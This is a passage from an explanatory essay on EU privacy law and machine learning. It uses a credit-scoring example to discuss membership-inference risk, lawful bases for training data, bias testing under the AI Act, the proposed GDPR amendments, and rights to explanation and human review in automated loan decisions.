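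Domingo-Ferrer argues that EU rules treat releasing a trained model as about as risky as releasing its training data, although an attacker would first have to mount a successful attack on the model. In his example, Alice wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in the training data. If she finds a person in the data with Neil's age, job and postcode, it could be someone else, unless the data cover the whole population, in which case she already knew that Neil was included. She might still learn his income, but only if everyone in the data who matches his description has a similar income. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that burdensome defences such as differential privacy may often be unnecessary, and that EU companies could compete more easily without them.

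Jebreel and colleagues assessed 13 well-known attacks that try to identify whose records were used to train a model, in 61 combinations of attack and data set. Their conditions included that the target model did not overfit and was nearly as accurate as the best available, that the attack needed only a practical amount of computation, and that at least 95% of the people it flagged were in the training data when one person in ten was. Of the 37 combinations with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used overfitted models. Only 16 of the 61 combinations gave reliable flags, and no attack met all the conditions. In a test on bank customers' records, the model was right on 92% of its training cases but only 75% of new ones. The attack's flags were 90% right on a list where half the people were in the training data, but would be only 50% right if one in ten were.

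This is good evidence that many published attacks would do little harm to a well-made credit scorer and its typical borrower. It does not show that every borrower is safe, because the result depends heavily on four assumptions about the attacker and the people at risk:

- Knowledge: Alice knows a few facts about Neil, so other people can match his description. A LiRA attacker has the full record, and hardly anyone else shares Neil's exact income, debts and payment dates. The sceptics can reply that such an attacker has little left to learn. That is less convincing when membership itself is sensitive, as Domingo-Ferrer accepts for a data set in which everyone has the same disease.
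- Certainty: the sceptics look for unequivocal conclusions. An insurer might act on a suspicion that is 70% likely to be right, and Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain flags can provide leads. The European Data Protection Board also counts information that an attacker can obtain only as a probable guess.
- Average or individual risk: a model can generalise well on average and still memorise a few unusual people, as the *Nature* study suggests. The Board's test covers every person in the training data, so those few are enough. Jebreel and colleagues object that different records can appear vulnerable each time a developer retrains a model, which makes a single flag less reliable.
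- Cost: Jebreel and colleagues rate any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive. That is realistic for large image and language models. Training 100 small credit models is cheap, although an outsider would still need suitable loan data.

The review's table also contains a counterexample on reliability. On Texas hospital records, LiRA identified 33% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If one person in ten were a member, about 97% of its flags would be correct. The review could not establish whether that model was overfitted, so the result is inconclusive.

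The credit-scoring firm should therefore test how much the model leaks about individual borrowers, particularly those with unusual records, before deciding whether it needs differential privacy. If only a few are exposed, it may be able to remove or generalise their records with little loss of accuracy. It would then need to test again, because removing the most exposed records can expose others.

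### What a failed attack proves

A firm that tries one simple attack and sees it fail has learned very little, because the result is evidence about that method only. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) found that no single attack was best across different models and data sets, and that combinations of attacks were more dependable. Brännvall and colleagues point out that weak attacks and average figures have led researchers to underestimate leakage by orders of magnitude.

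Measuring very low false-positive rates also takes tens of thousands of non-members, which a small lender may not have. With only 1,000, a rate of 0.1% means one person wrongly flagged. If an attack flags none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The conclusion also depends on the tester's access to the model. A test through the hosted service doesn't show what a thief with the parameter file could do. A failed attack is more informative when the attacker had every advantage, as the firm does when it tests its own model. It has the real training data, knows exactly how it built the model and can train as many shadow models as it likes. If its best attack still does no better than guessing for any borrower, an outsider with the same access is unlikely to succeed, at least with present methods.

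Differential privacy gives a stronger assurance because its bound applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. But the bound holds only if the implementation is correct, and Alrawajfeh and colleagues list privacy-accounting mistakes, badly calibrated noise and software bugs among the failures of real systems. They checked part of PrivTab's proof by computer, which does not verify the running software, so they also attacked it. If an attack on a differentially private model exceeds the stated bound by more than chance can explain, the implementation or the claimed ε is wrong.

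## May personal data be used to train a model and to check it for bias?

Leakage tests and added noise limit what the credit scorer reveals about past borrowers, but they do not entitle the software firm to use the borrowers' records. The firm needs a legal basis before training starts, and if it trains without one, it risks an order to erase its data or even the model.

If the firm asked every borrower for consent, borrowers could refuse or later withdraw. Those who had missed payments would probably refuse more often, so the firm would train on unusually reliable people. The contract basis covers only processing that the borrower's own loan requires, and nobody's loan depends on the firm's new product, so the remaining option is legitimate interests.

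### The legitimate-interest test for the borrowers' records

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping set out the test in three steps, and the firm can follow the same steps for the records it buys.

A company relying on legitimate interests begins by naming its interest, which must be lawful, clearly worded, and real at the time. Selling a model that predicts whether people will repay consumer loans qualifies, but keeping the records in case a future product needs them is too speculative.

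The firm then has to show that it needs the data, which means that the records help to achieve the purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Names and street addresses clearly fail this test. The firm can check each of the other columns by training the model with and without it and comparing the accuracy. If dropping the borrower's occupation makes no difference, the firm doesn't need it. The firm should also try artificial records, although a program can generate realistic loan records only by imitating real ones.

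The last step weighs the firm's interest against the borrowers'. The EDPB treats financial data as highly private, which counts against the firm. The borrowers' expectations also count against it, because someone who gave a lender her payslips to get a car loan would hardly expect a software company to train a model on them years later. A sentence in the lender's privacy notice helps but isn't decisive, because meeting the duty to inform people doesn't by itself mean they could reasonably expect the use.

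Safeguards can tip the balance in the firm's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so ordinary security doesn't help. Letting every borrower opt out before training without giving a reason does help, because it goes further than the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which depends on grounds relating to the person's own situation.

The firm must also inform the borrowers, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In the EDPB's examples, a developer that collects twenty years of forum posts without direct identifiers may publish a notice on its website, but one that takes posts from 5,000 named members of a closed group, with their email addresses, must write to each of them. The firm is closer to the second developer, because the lenders have their borrowers' contact details and could send the notice on its behalf.

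The lenders collected the records to manage loans, so they also have to establish that selling them for product development is compatible with that purpose, or find another ground for the sale. If they can do either, the firm can probably rely on legitimate interests, provided it removes direct identifiers, informs the borrowers and gives them time to opt out, but its case is weak if it doesn't inform them.

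### Scraping the web for generative AI

A developer that scrapes the web to train a text or image generator takes the same three steps but knows far less about whose data it has. It can hardly ever get consent, and the absence of a robots.txt file, which tells automated programs what they may copy from a site, does not count as consent.

A developer can state its interest fairly easily. Even if it has not decided what a general-purpose model will be used for, it can describe the objective, for example whether the project is commercial or scientific. Showing that the processing is necessary is harder. The EDPB does not prohibit very large training sets, but a developer that copies a large part of the internet may fail this step if narrower collection would have been enough.

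In the balancing step, the EDPB lists harms that barely arise with loan records. People may censor themselves if they expect companies to copy whatever they post, and a model may help someone identify an anonymous writer or produce deepfakes. People can reasonably expect scraping if they post on an open platform that warns them about it, but not if the platform blocks scrapers and forbids the use of its content for AI.

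In one EDPB example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, with no extra protection for the training data or against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, the developer of a text model may generally pass the legitimate interests test if it uses only openly accessible material that people clearly made public themselves, leaves out copyrighted content that it has no right to mine, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people to exercise their rights. Most real projects fall between these examples, which give little guidance on which missing safeguard would rule out legitimate interests.

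Special-category data cause a further difficulty, because a scraper will collect posts about illness, religion or sexuality even if the developer doesn't want them. The EDPB relies here on *GC and Others* (2019). In that case the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer may be able to use this reasoning if its processing resembles a search engine's, it collects the data only incidentally, it could not have identified them in advance, and it works to prevent their spread. It must filter before collecting, delete what it finds, test the model against extraction attacks and monitor the output.

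The analogy is open to doubt because the Court thought that a search engine should act mainly when someone asks it to remove a result, whereas a developer chooses its training data and builds a product from them. The measures are also hard to carry out in full. *Regulating the irreversible* (privacyworld.blog, 2026) criticises the gap between the difficulties the EDPB admits and what it still requires. For example, the EDPB acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026, so the final guidelines may differ.

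### What one scraped data set contains

An audit gives some idea of how well filtering works in practice. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images taken from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 images showed people's CVs.

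The curators ran software to detect and blur faces, but the audit estimated that it missed at least 100 million images of real faces. The software found about 91% of faces in the curators' own test, but missing 9% in a collection this large leaves a very large number of people exposed. Anyone who downloads the data can also switch the blurring off. Even with faces blurred, models trained on the data could classify people's race and gender much better than chance.

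CommonPool is difficult to correct because its curators released a table of links, and each user runs a script that downloads the images. Deleting a link from the table does not remove the copies that users already have. Users had downloaded the DataComp data sets about 2.2 million times when Hong and colleagues wrote. The script also ignored current site-wide robots.txt files, although many sites have restricted scraping since the snapshots were taken. The curators intended the collection for academic research, but their licence allows commercial use.

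The audit covers one collection of images and captions, and its totals are estimates. Finding a CV in the data doesn't prove that a model trained on them would reproduce it. But the audit does show that a developer can't assume a scraped data set is free of personal data because somebody has filtered it. Hong and colleagues note that the GDPR, unlike the privacy laws of California and Oregon, has no general exemption for public information. Its exception for sensitive data that people have manifestly made public covers only what they disclosed themselves, so it wouldn't cover medical records that a clinic leaked.

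### Representative data and minimal data

From December 2027, the credit-scoring firm must also comply with Article 10 of the AI Act. Its training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the bank will use the system on, and reflect the setting in which the bank will use it. The firm must examine the data for gaps and biases that could lead to discrimination, and take measures against them.

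The GDPR's minimisation principle requires data to be adequate, even though it seems to favour using less data. A dataset too small to score young applicants properly is not adequate. The GDPR and the AI Act also both exclude irrelevant columns and penalise inaccurate records.

Suppose the firm has 100,000 records, of which 2,000 concern borrowers under 25, and the model performs badly for them. Buying another 100,000 records at random would add about 2,000 young borrowers. The firm could add the same number by buying only 2,000 records of young borrowers. Article 10 supports buying more data on this group, and minimisation requires the smaller purchase. The firm can justify the total size of its dataset in a similar way, by training on growing samples and stopping when more records no longer improve the results for any relevant group.

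Making the data representative can still conflict with protecting people's privacy. The firm's data cover only people who got a loan, whereas the bank will score everyone who applies. To represent all applicants, the firm would need information about rejected applicants too. It could buy their later payment histories from a credit bureau, but these people never became the lenders' customers and would be even more surprised to find their data in the training set. The model also needs more records from small groups to treat their members fairly, but these people may be the easiest to identify, as the medical study in *Nature* found for underrepresented patients.

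Article 10 makes it easier to explain why such data are necessary, but it does not replace the balancing test. So the firm could lawfully decide that the rejected applicants' interests prevail. It would then have to tell the bank about the gap, and perhaps advise against using the scorer for people who resemble those applicants.

### Training without pooling the records

Federated learning avoids some of this conflict. The firm sends the same starting model to, say, five lenders. Each lender trains it on its own borrowers and returns only the changed parameters. The firm then averages them, giving more weight to lenders with more records, and sends the result back for another round:

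new model = (n₁ × model₁ + … + n₅ × model₅) / (n₁ + … + n₅)

Here n₁ is the number of records that the first lender used, and so on. No lender sells its records, and there is no central copy to steal. Lenders that would refuse to hand over their data may agree to take part, which can make the training data more representative.

The exchanged numbers can still reveal personal data. Suppose the scorer is a logistic formula and a lender sends an update calculated from one borrower, Anna. The update for the income weight is (p − y) × income, where p is the predicted probability of default and y is 1 if Anna defaulted and 0 if she did not. The update for the constant term is p − y. Dividing the first by the second gives Anna's exact income, and a negative p − y shows that she defaulted. If each update covers thousands of borrowers, this division no longer gives any one person's income. The lenders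 can also add noise to their updates or encrypt them so that the firm sees only the sum.

Federated learning doesn't remove the need for a legal basis, because a lender that trains on its own borrowers' records is still processing them for a new purpose. If the lenders and the firm are joint controllers, they also have to agree on who answers borrowers' requests about their data.

Federated learning also makes Article 10 harder to meet, because the firm, as provider, must find errors and gaps in data that it can't see. One lender may record a missed payment after 30 days and another after 90, and the averaged model will mix the two without anyone noticing. A lender that corrupts its data, by accident or on purpose, is harder to catch. If the firm wants to erase one borrower's influence by retraining, it needs all the lenders to take part again. Federated learning suits a group of lenders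 that use the same definitions and can each run the firm's data checks on their own computers.

### Why a test for discrimination needs sensitive data

The firm could leave ethnicity out of the training data and still build a scorer that disadvantages an ethnic minority, because other columns, such as postcode or type of job, can stand in for it. To check for this, the firm has to compare results between ethnic groups.

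The firm might test the scorer on 1,000 past borrowers who all repaid their loans and find that it would have rejected 120 of them, or 12%. If 900 of the borrowers belong to the majority and 100 to a minority, the 120 could be 90 majority borrowers (10%) and 30 minority borrowers (30%). The scorer would then wrongly reject reliable minority borrowers three times as often as majority ones, and the firm couldn't discover this without knowing each borrower's group.

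Article 9 of the GDPR bars the firm from using data on ethnicity unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special-category data, so the firm can test how the scorer treats women or young people under its ordinary legal basis. Explicit consent would allow the firm to test for ethnic bias, but the people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse. Guessing ethnicity from surnames does not avoid the ban, because the Court of Justice has held that data revealing a sensitive trait indirectly can also be special-category data.

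Another exception, Article 9(2)(g), allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but only on the basis of an EU or national law that is proportionate and provides safeguards. Article 4a of the AI Act provides that basis for bias testing.

### Who may use Article 4a, and on what terms

The first paragraph of Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus on AI inserted, covers providers of high-risk systems, who must look for bias under Article 10. The second paragraph extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The second paragraph does not require them to test for bias.

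In the example, the firm falls under the first paragraph and the bank under the second. If a bank's scorer handles only holiday loans and is therefore not high-risk, the bank may now use Article 4a as well. The legislators also wanted to let providers test while they prepare for the high-risk rules, so the firm does not have to wait until December 2027 to test.

Anyone who relies on Article 4a may use the data only as far as is "strictly necessary", which limits which traits a firm records and for how many people. In the test above, the 30% rejection rate among the 100 minority borrowers has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 39%. Including 400 minority borrowers would halve the uncertainty, but the interval for 100 is already well above the majority's 10%. The firm therefore could not justify collecting data on thousands more people just to prove that a gap exists. If the gap were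 three percentage points, it would need many more people.

Six conditions then apply, on top of the GDPR's own rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively. Comparing rejection rates between postcodes may be a useful first check, but it doesn't show whether the scorer treats two neighbours of different ethnicity differently.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the firm applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
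- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the firm controls and documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its GDPR record of processing explains why it strictly needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The ban on sharing is likely to cause the most trouble. Loan files often don't record ethnicity, so someone has to ask the borrowers. If the bank surveys its own applicants under Article 4a, it can't pass their answers to the firm. It can run the test itself and send the firm only the error rates for each group. Read literally, the condition also bars an outside auditor from seeing the data, and it is unclear whether a cloud company that stores the file counts as another party.

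Deletion creates a smaller problem. A model corrected this year may become biased again when the firm retrains it next year, but the firm will already have deleted the data it needs to check for this. It can keep the group error rates if they identify nobody, but it may have to collect the underlying data again.

Article 4a covers correction as well as detection. The firm could give minority borrowers who repaid more weight in training, or drop a column that stands in for ethnicity. Adding ethnicity as an input to the finished scorer would be much harder to defend, because the bank would then use it to make decisions about new applicants. Breaking the conditions would also mean failing the AI Act's quality criteria for high-risk systems, since the amended Article 10 includes them.

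The firm still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Once Article 10 of the AI Act applies, the firm can rely on its legal obligation to look for bias. Until then, and for the bank's voluntary tests, the basis would normally be legitimate interests.

### What the data protection authorities obtained

*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, adopted on 20 January 2026, is the response of the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to the Commission's draft of Article 4a and the other amendments. The two bodies supported the extension in principle. They reasoned that bias testing puts the people in the test data at some additional risk, but that undetected bias may harm everyone the system later assesses. They also accepted that no list of high-risk systems can include every system that may cause such harm. Most of their objections concerned the extension's limits.

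| Request in January 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Restore "strictly necessary" for all users of Article 4a; the draft had only "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Done |
| Outside the high-risk class, allow the use only against sufficiently serious bias | Partly done: the text lists the relevant harms but sets no threshold of seriousness |
| Give examples of such systems | One example in a recital: tools that score applications for public permits or licences |
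| Make clear whether bias testing becomes a duty for everyone | Done: it does not |
| Keep registration of listed systems that providers consider not to be high-risk | Done, with less information to register |
| Involve data protection authorities in EU-level sandboxes | Largely done; the Commission will set the details |
| Keep the duty to ensure sufficient AI literacy among staff | Not done: providers and deployers must only support it |

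The authorities got most of what they wanted on special-category data, and the "strictly necessary" requirement matters most because it applies to every use. The missing threshold leaves a gap, because a company could argue that almost any unequal result has some negative effect on fundamental rights, and use that to justify collecting data on its customers' health or religion to improve a minor product. The six conditions make this laborious but don't rule it out. The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of such processing. Article 4a does not name a supervisor, although the GDPR still applies alongside it.

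### The proposal to change the GDPR

Article 4a concerns sensitive data that a company collects on purpose. The data omnibus proposal of November 2025 would change the rules for ordinary training data and for sensitive data that end up in it by accident. The Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. It also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data.

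The Council, which represents the member states' governments, reversed its position on Article 88c. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text dropped the new definition. In April, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the Council had also rejected Article 88c in its next draft, although the EDPB and EDPS had supported the article in February on condition that the legislators added safeguards. The provision returned as Article 88bis in the negotiating position that the Council announced on 21 October 2026.

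According to the summary by Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, the text allows companies to process personal data for developing and operating AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Safeguards and a right to object apply whatever the legal basis. Special-category data may remain in training data only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The definition of personal data is unchanged, but a new Article 25a provides that pseudonymised data are not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people they relate to.

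For the credit-scoring firm, Article 25a could matter more than Article 88bis. If the lenders replaced names with codes and the firm had no way to identify anyone, it could train without a legal basis, much as the Court's reasoning in *EDPS v SRB* already suggests. It would have to be careful when selling the model to a bank that could identify some borrowers. The rule on residual data would help if payment histories happened to reveal visits to a clinic or donations to a church. It wouldn't cover ethnicity data that the firm deliberately collects for a bias test, so Article 4a would still apply.

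Supporters expect more legal certainty and lower costs. Many developers already rely on legitimate interests, but lawyers dispute how far that basis extends, and a clear provision could spare companies from getting different answers in different countries. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has promised savings of €5 billion by 2029 for the whole package, including the AI Act changes. That total is little help in estimating what Article 88bis would save. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, whose country chaired the negotiations, said that the agreement maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

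The privacy organisation noyb (2026) calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It reads Article 88bis as creating a presumption that an AI company's interest prevails, even over the interests of people who were never its customers and for data they entered decades ago. It also objects that the promised safeguards add nothing, because the GDPR already contains them. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they have the most data.

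The central question is whether noyb is right about the presumption. Cornelißen reads the same provision as leaving the balancing test intact, because the test is part of the legitimate-interests basis that the provision refers to. On that reading, the firm would still have to weigh its borrowers' expectations, and a company with no safeguards could still fail the test. The right to object would also extend slightly, since it doesn't now apply to processing based on consent or a contract. But if informed readers disagree this much before adoption, the provision may not provide the certainty that is the best argument for it. The Parliament and the Council could settle the point by adding a sentence that says companies must still carry out the balancing test in each case.

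Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that a special rule for AI would break the GDPR's principle of not regulating particular technologies. Germany pressed for looser rules, including exemptions for some companies and non-profit organisations. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position. noyb wrongly lists Germany among the supporters, though Germany had earlier wanted more deregulation.

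The Council's position is not law. The Parliament plans to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions negotiate with the Commission. A firm that trains a credit scorer in early 2027 will therefore do so under the existing test. The Parliament's two lead negotiators, who have more than 1,500 amendments to consider, disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. A joint draft from two committees in June largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

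## What is a person owed when a model helps to decide about them?

Ben applies on a bank's website for an €8,000 car loan. The bank runs the software firm's credit scorer and refuses him a minute later. Unlike the past borrowers, he has no data in the training set. He wants to know why the bank refused him and wants somebody to look at his case again.

### Notice and access under the GDPR

The bank must tell Ben some things even if he does not ask. Article 13 of the GDPR covers data he supplies, such as his income, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency's record of his debts. In both cases the bank must state why it uses the data and on what legal basis. If it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts, it must also tell him so, give him "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of this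 processing for him.

Article 15 lets Ben request the same information and a copy of his data, including the score, which is also personal data about him. The bank must normally answer within a month, and the first copy is free. If the file wrongly records a missed payment, he can demand a correction.

Ben's right to an account of the model's logic is certain only for decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The regulation requires this information "at least in those cases", so the right may apply to other decisions too, but a bank whose employees make the actual decision could argue that it owes Ben his data and nothing about the model.

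### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them similarly significantly. The leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (Case C-634/21, 2023), concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a bank must comply even if the person affected does not know about the right.

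The bank may decide by machine alone only if this is necessary for a contract with Ben, if EU or national law authorises it and protects him, or if he explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let him obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special-category data.

The contract exception applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. A bank with thousands of online applications a day can argue that it could not offer quick, cheap loans without automated decisions. But one can also argue that automation is only convenient, since bank employees decided on loans long before scoring software existed. Consent is a safer basis if Ben has a real choice, for example between an instant automated answer and an employee's decision within three days.

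### When the score is itself the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided on contracts. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

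The CJEU held that it could, and worked through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but its recitals include "a measure" and give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court found the concept broad enough to include the calculation of a probability that someone will repay.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated.
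- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court found this condition met because the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender might have to but would generally lack the information to do so.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the German provision regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The CJEU added that a national law authorising such scoring must contain safeguards and that the processing still needs a legal basis. It also held that a state may not decide in advance the result of weighing the company's interests against the person's.

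The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly". It relies on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, this finding makes the score a decision, and the classification would be less clear without it. So the same score could be a decision when one lender follows it but only information when another treats it as one item among many. An agency can't tell from its own files how lenders use its scores, so it has to ask them or assume that Article 22 applies.

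Ben's position is simpler than OQ's because the bank both produces the score and refuses the loan. Even if the firm hosts the software, it acts only as the bank's processor, so he can direct all his requests to the bank. If the firm instead scored people on its own account and sold the results to lenders, it would be in SCHUFA's position.

### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was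 very good.

An Austrian court held in a final decision that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce that decision, the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer.

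The CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form that lets her understand which data the system used and contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

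Suppose the bank's scorer were a simple points table with a pass mark of 45:

| Item | Ben's figure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 40 |
| Monthly income, 1 point per €100 | €2,400 | +24 |
| Monthly debt payments, minus 1 point per €25 | €450 | −18 |
| Missed payments in the past two years, minus 8 points each | 1 | −8 |
| Total | | 38 |

Ben would have passed with no missed payment (46 points), with debt payments of €275 (45) or with an income of €3,100 (45). The bank can tell him this in a sentence without giving him the table. If it mentioned only his income, he would not learn that the missed payment counted against him, and that might be the one entry he could prove wrong. A neural network has no fixed number of points per euro, but the bank can find such changes by running altered copies of his application through it until one passes.

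The bank also has to explain the score it actually used. The CJEU held that if Dun & Bradstreet had sent the phone operator a different profile from the one it showed CK, she could get access to the one the operator received, and the agency would have to explain the difference.

### Weighing the explanation against a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more, and Austrian law as a rule excluded access that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's data.

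In Ben's case, the bank might give the authority the full points table. The authority could tell him which items counted and how much each would have had to change, while keeping the exact points secret.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, further questions are likely about when and how companies should consult an authority, and the authorities will probably face an additional burden. That burden could be heavy, since a large bank refuses far more applicants than an authority could review individually. Banks therefore have good reason to write explanations that reveal no secrets in the first place, and the alternative-outcome method makes this feasible for most credit scorers.

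### What the AI Act adds

Credit scoring is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the Act's rules apply to Ben's loan even if a person takes part in the decision.

Article 14 requires the provider, here the software firm, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Under Article 26(2), the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

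Article 26(11) requires the bank to tell Ben that it is using a high-risk system on him, even if the system only assists an employee. The bank does not have to explain anything at that point.

Article 86 gives a person refused a car loan a right to an explanation if the bank based its decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects him. He must also believe that the decision harms his health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused car loan does not obviously harm any of these, but he could point to his right to equal treatment if he suspects discrimination. If these conditions are met, the bank owes him "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

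Under Article 86(3), this right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. If the scorer alone refused Ben, he already has a right to an explanation under the GDPR and must rely on that. If an employee made a real decision with the score in front of her, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply and Article 86 covers the case. The two rights may also complement each other, because the GDPR explanation concerns how the automated system used Ben's data. Suppose the bank also has a rule, outside the model, that nobody on a fixed-term contract may borrow more than €5,000. That rule could be a main element of the decision, and Article 86 would then entitle Ben to hear about it.

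Articles 14 and 26 apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The date for Article 86 is less clear. Formally, it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI did not postpone its chapter. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Ben could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

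Ben would probably lose that argument, because the amended Article 111 exempts every scorer now in use unless its design changes significantly after the start date. In practice he has only his GDPR rights until December 2027, and perhaps longer if the bank keeps its old scorer unchanged.

### Does human oversight take a decision out of Article 22?

The AI Act obliges a bank to have people oversee its scorer, but that oversight does not by itself stop a decision from being "solely" automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act's oversight rules do not require anybody to look at Ben's application. An employee who monitors weekly refusal rates, investigates anomalies and can switch the scorer off does much of what Articles 14 and 26 call for, even if the scorer refuses Ben without human involvement. Article 22 depends on how the bank reached the particular decision. Article 2(7) of the AI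 Act also leaves the GDPR unaffected, so complying with the oversight rules could not exempt the bank from Article 22.

A bank that reviews only some applications has the same problem. If it automatically rejects the lowest-scoring applicants and has employees examine the borderline ones, even a careful review doesn't help the people it rejected automatically.

Having an employee handle every file is not enough to avoid Article 22. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the SCHUFA judgment as applying the article even where bank staff took part, because they followed the score in almost all cases. The EU authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, which the CJEU cited in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, require more than a token gesture. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant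 data.

Two employees at the bank could have the same job title even though only the second really reviews the model's score. The first sees the score and a "confirm" button, handles forty files an hour, and has to justify her decision in writing only when she disagrees with the model. The second sees Ben's documents, can phone him about the missed payment, can approve the loan without a manager's permission, and records her reasons whatever she decides.

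The SCHUFA finding suggests that nominal review is common, but it is limited evidence of how reviewers behave. It comes from one court's description of German lending, and lenders' frequent agreement with the score does not prove that they defer to it. They may refuse low scorers because the rest of the application is weak too.

A bank can test how much its staff rely on applicants' scores. Suppose they refuse 97 of every 100 applicants who score below the pass mark. The bank gives them 100 old files from the same group with the scores hidden. If they now refuse 94, the score made little difference. If they refuse only 60, the score accounts for about 37 of the 97 refusals, and the bank would struggle to deny that its decisions draw strongly on the score. The CJEU has not said what result would count as drawing strongly, and reviewers may take more care when they know they are being tested,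 but the bank would have figures to show an authority.

Properly reviewing every file is expensive. An organisation can instead accept that Article 22 of the GDPR applies, rely on one of its exceptions, and offer a thorough human review to applicants who ask for it. For Ben, that is better than an employee who always follows the model's recommendation, because he gets an explanation, a chance to object and a new review of his file.

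### Would the data omnibus change Article 22?

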